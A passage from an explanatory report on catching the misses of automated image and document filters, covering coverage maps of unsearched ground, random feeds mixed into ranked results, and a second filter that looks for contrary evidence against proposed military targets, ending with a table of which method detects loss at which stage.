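A map of unsearched areas is easier to use. Many search maps show where the drone flew, but a leader needs to know how likely the drone was to find someone there. The map could leave ground blank if no camera saw it, hatch it if nobody knows the filter's recall in those conditions, and shade the rest by probability of detection. The shading requires recall figures for the relevant light, weather and height. If those figures were too high, the map would give false reassurance, as the silent beacons did in the Atlantic. Capping the probability at 90%, as Stone and colleagues did, would keep any area from appearing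 fully searched.

The legal guide gives another reason to check which areas were left off the map. It does not require recall figures for keyword searches, partly because lawyers might collect fewer documents to improve the figure, and almost nobody checks for losses at the collection stage. A rescue service that judged its teams on recall could similarly encourage them to fly only over easy ground.

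### A random feed beside the ranked one

An elusion test is usually a separate job, which a busy team can postpone. A display could instead mix a few randomly chosen rejected pictures into the ranked ones. If one picture in 20 had been a rejected one, the reviewers in Japan would have checked about 275 of them along with the 5,234 flagged pictures. At ten seconds per picture, this would have added 46 minutes to more than 14 hours of work.

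Reviewers should know that the feed mixes randomly chosen pictures with flagged ones, but not which are which, so that they look at both with the same care. If they could pick out the random ones, they might hurry through them, expecting to find nothing.

The feed would probably not have included Wu-Murad. Each dropped frame has a 2% chance of being included, so even if she had appeared in 20 of them, the chance of including at least one would have been about one in three. The feed is mainly useful for warning a team that the filter is missing many targets, and for supplying representative examples for retraining it.

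Designers can also sample at random from all the pictures the sensor collected. This gives an estimate of the base rate, but the sample will include some pictures the filter has already flagged. In Japan, it would have taken about 416 pictures sampled this way to learn as much about misses as from 300 pictures the filter dropped.

Little evidence shows that random feeds improve decisions. In the wildfire test by Geng and colleagues, unscored images displaced a few useful ones on the satellite's link, but the test did not measure how people on the ground would have used the unscored images. A trial could give two groups of analysts the same filter, add a random feed for one group, and compare how soon each group noticed that the filter had begun to fail.

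### A second filter that looks for contrary evidence

A second filter could check each proposed military target for evidence against it, such as a playground, a school website or a separate entrance. A rescue team could use one to look for signs that a missing person had left the search area.

The second filter's value depends on how many of the first filter's misses it finds, so its overall recall is a poor guide. If the first filter misses 20% of targets and the second finds half of those, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If the second finds only the same 80% as the first, it adds nothing. Measuring this takes many known targets. If the first filter misses ten of 40 seeded targets and the second finds five of those ten, the true share of misses that the second filter finds could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

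The contrary filter should also use different sources, such as recent images or public maps, instead of rereading the same target file.

This method takes more attention than the others, because someone has to resolve every objection. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten civilian buildings, and the second filter finds seven of them but also raises doubts about 5% of the rest. Officers must then examine about 57 files, 50 of them flagged wrongly. The extra work is well worth it to prevent seven mistaken strikes, as long as officers do not start dismissing objections without checking them.

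In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers did not make people more accurate overall. Contrary evidence that an officer can check, such as a photograph of a playground, may help more than another argument.

### Which method detects which loss

A team with little time could start by mapping unsearched areas, checking a random sample of a few hundred rejected items, and planting seeds during training. The table shows at which of the four stages each method can detect loss.

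| Method | Never collected | Collected but not kept | Kept but not shown | Shown but not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the discard pile | No | Only if drawn before deletion | Yes, if misses are common | No |
| Seeds on the ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeds pasted into the data | No | Yes, if added before deletion | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent searches | Only if each collects its own data | Only if each keeps different data | Yes, except for shared blind spots | Only if different people review the same items separately |
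| Search theory and coverage maps | Yes, as unsearched ground | Yes, if skipped data count as unsearched | Only as a probability, based on known recall | Only as a probability, if it includes reviewers' misses |
| Log of dropped items | No | Shows what was deleted and why, but not what it contained | Shows where to look | Only if it also records what people opened |
| Random feed | No | Only if drawn before deletion | Yes, if misses are common | No |
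| Second filter for contrary evidence | Only if it uses other sources | Only if it runs before deletion or uses other sources | Yes | Partly, by raising ignored evidence again |
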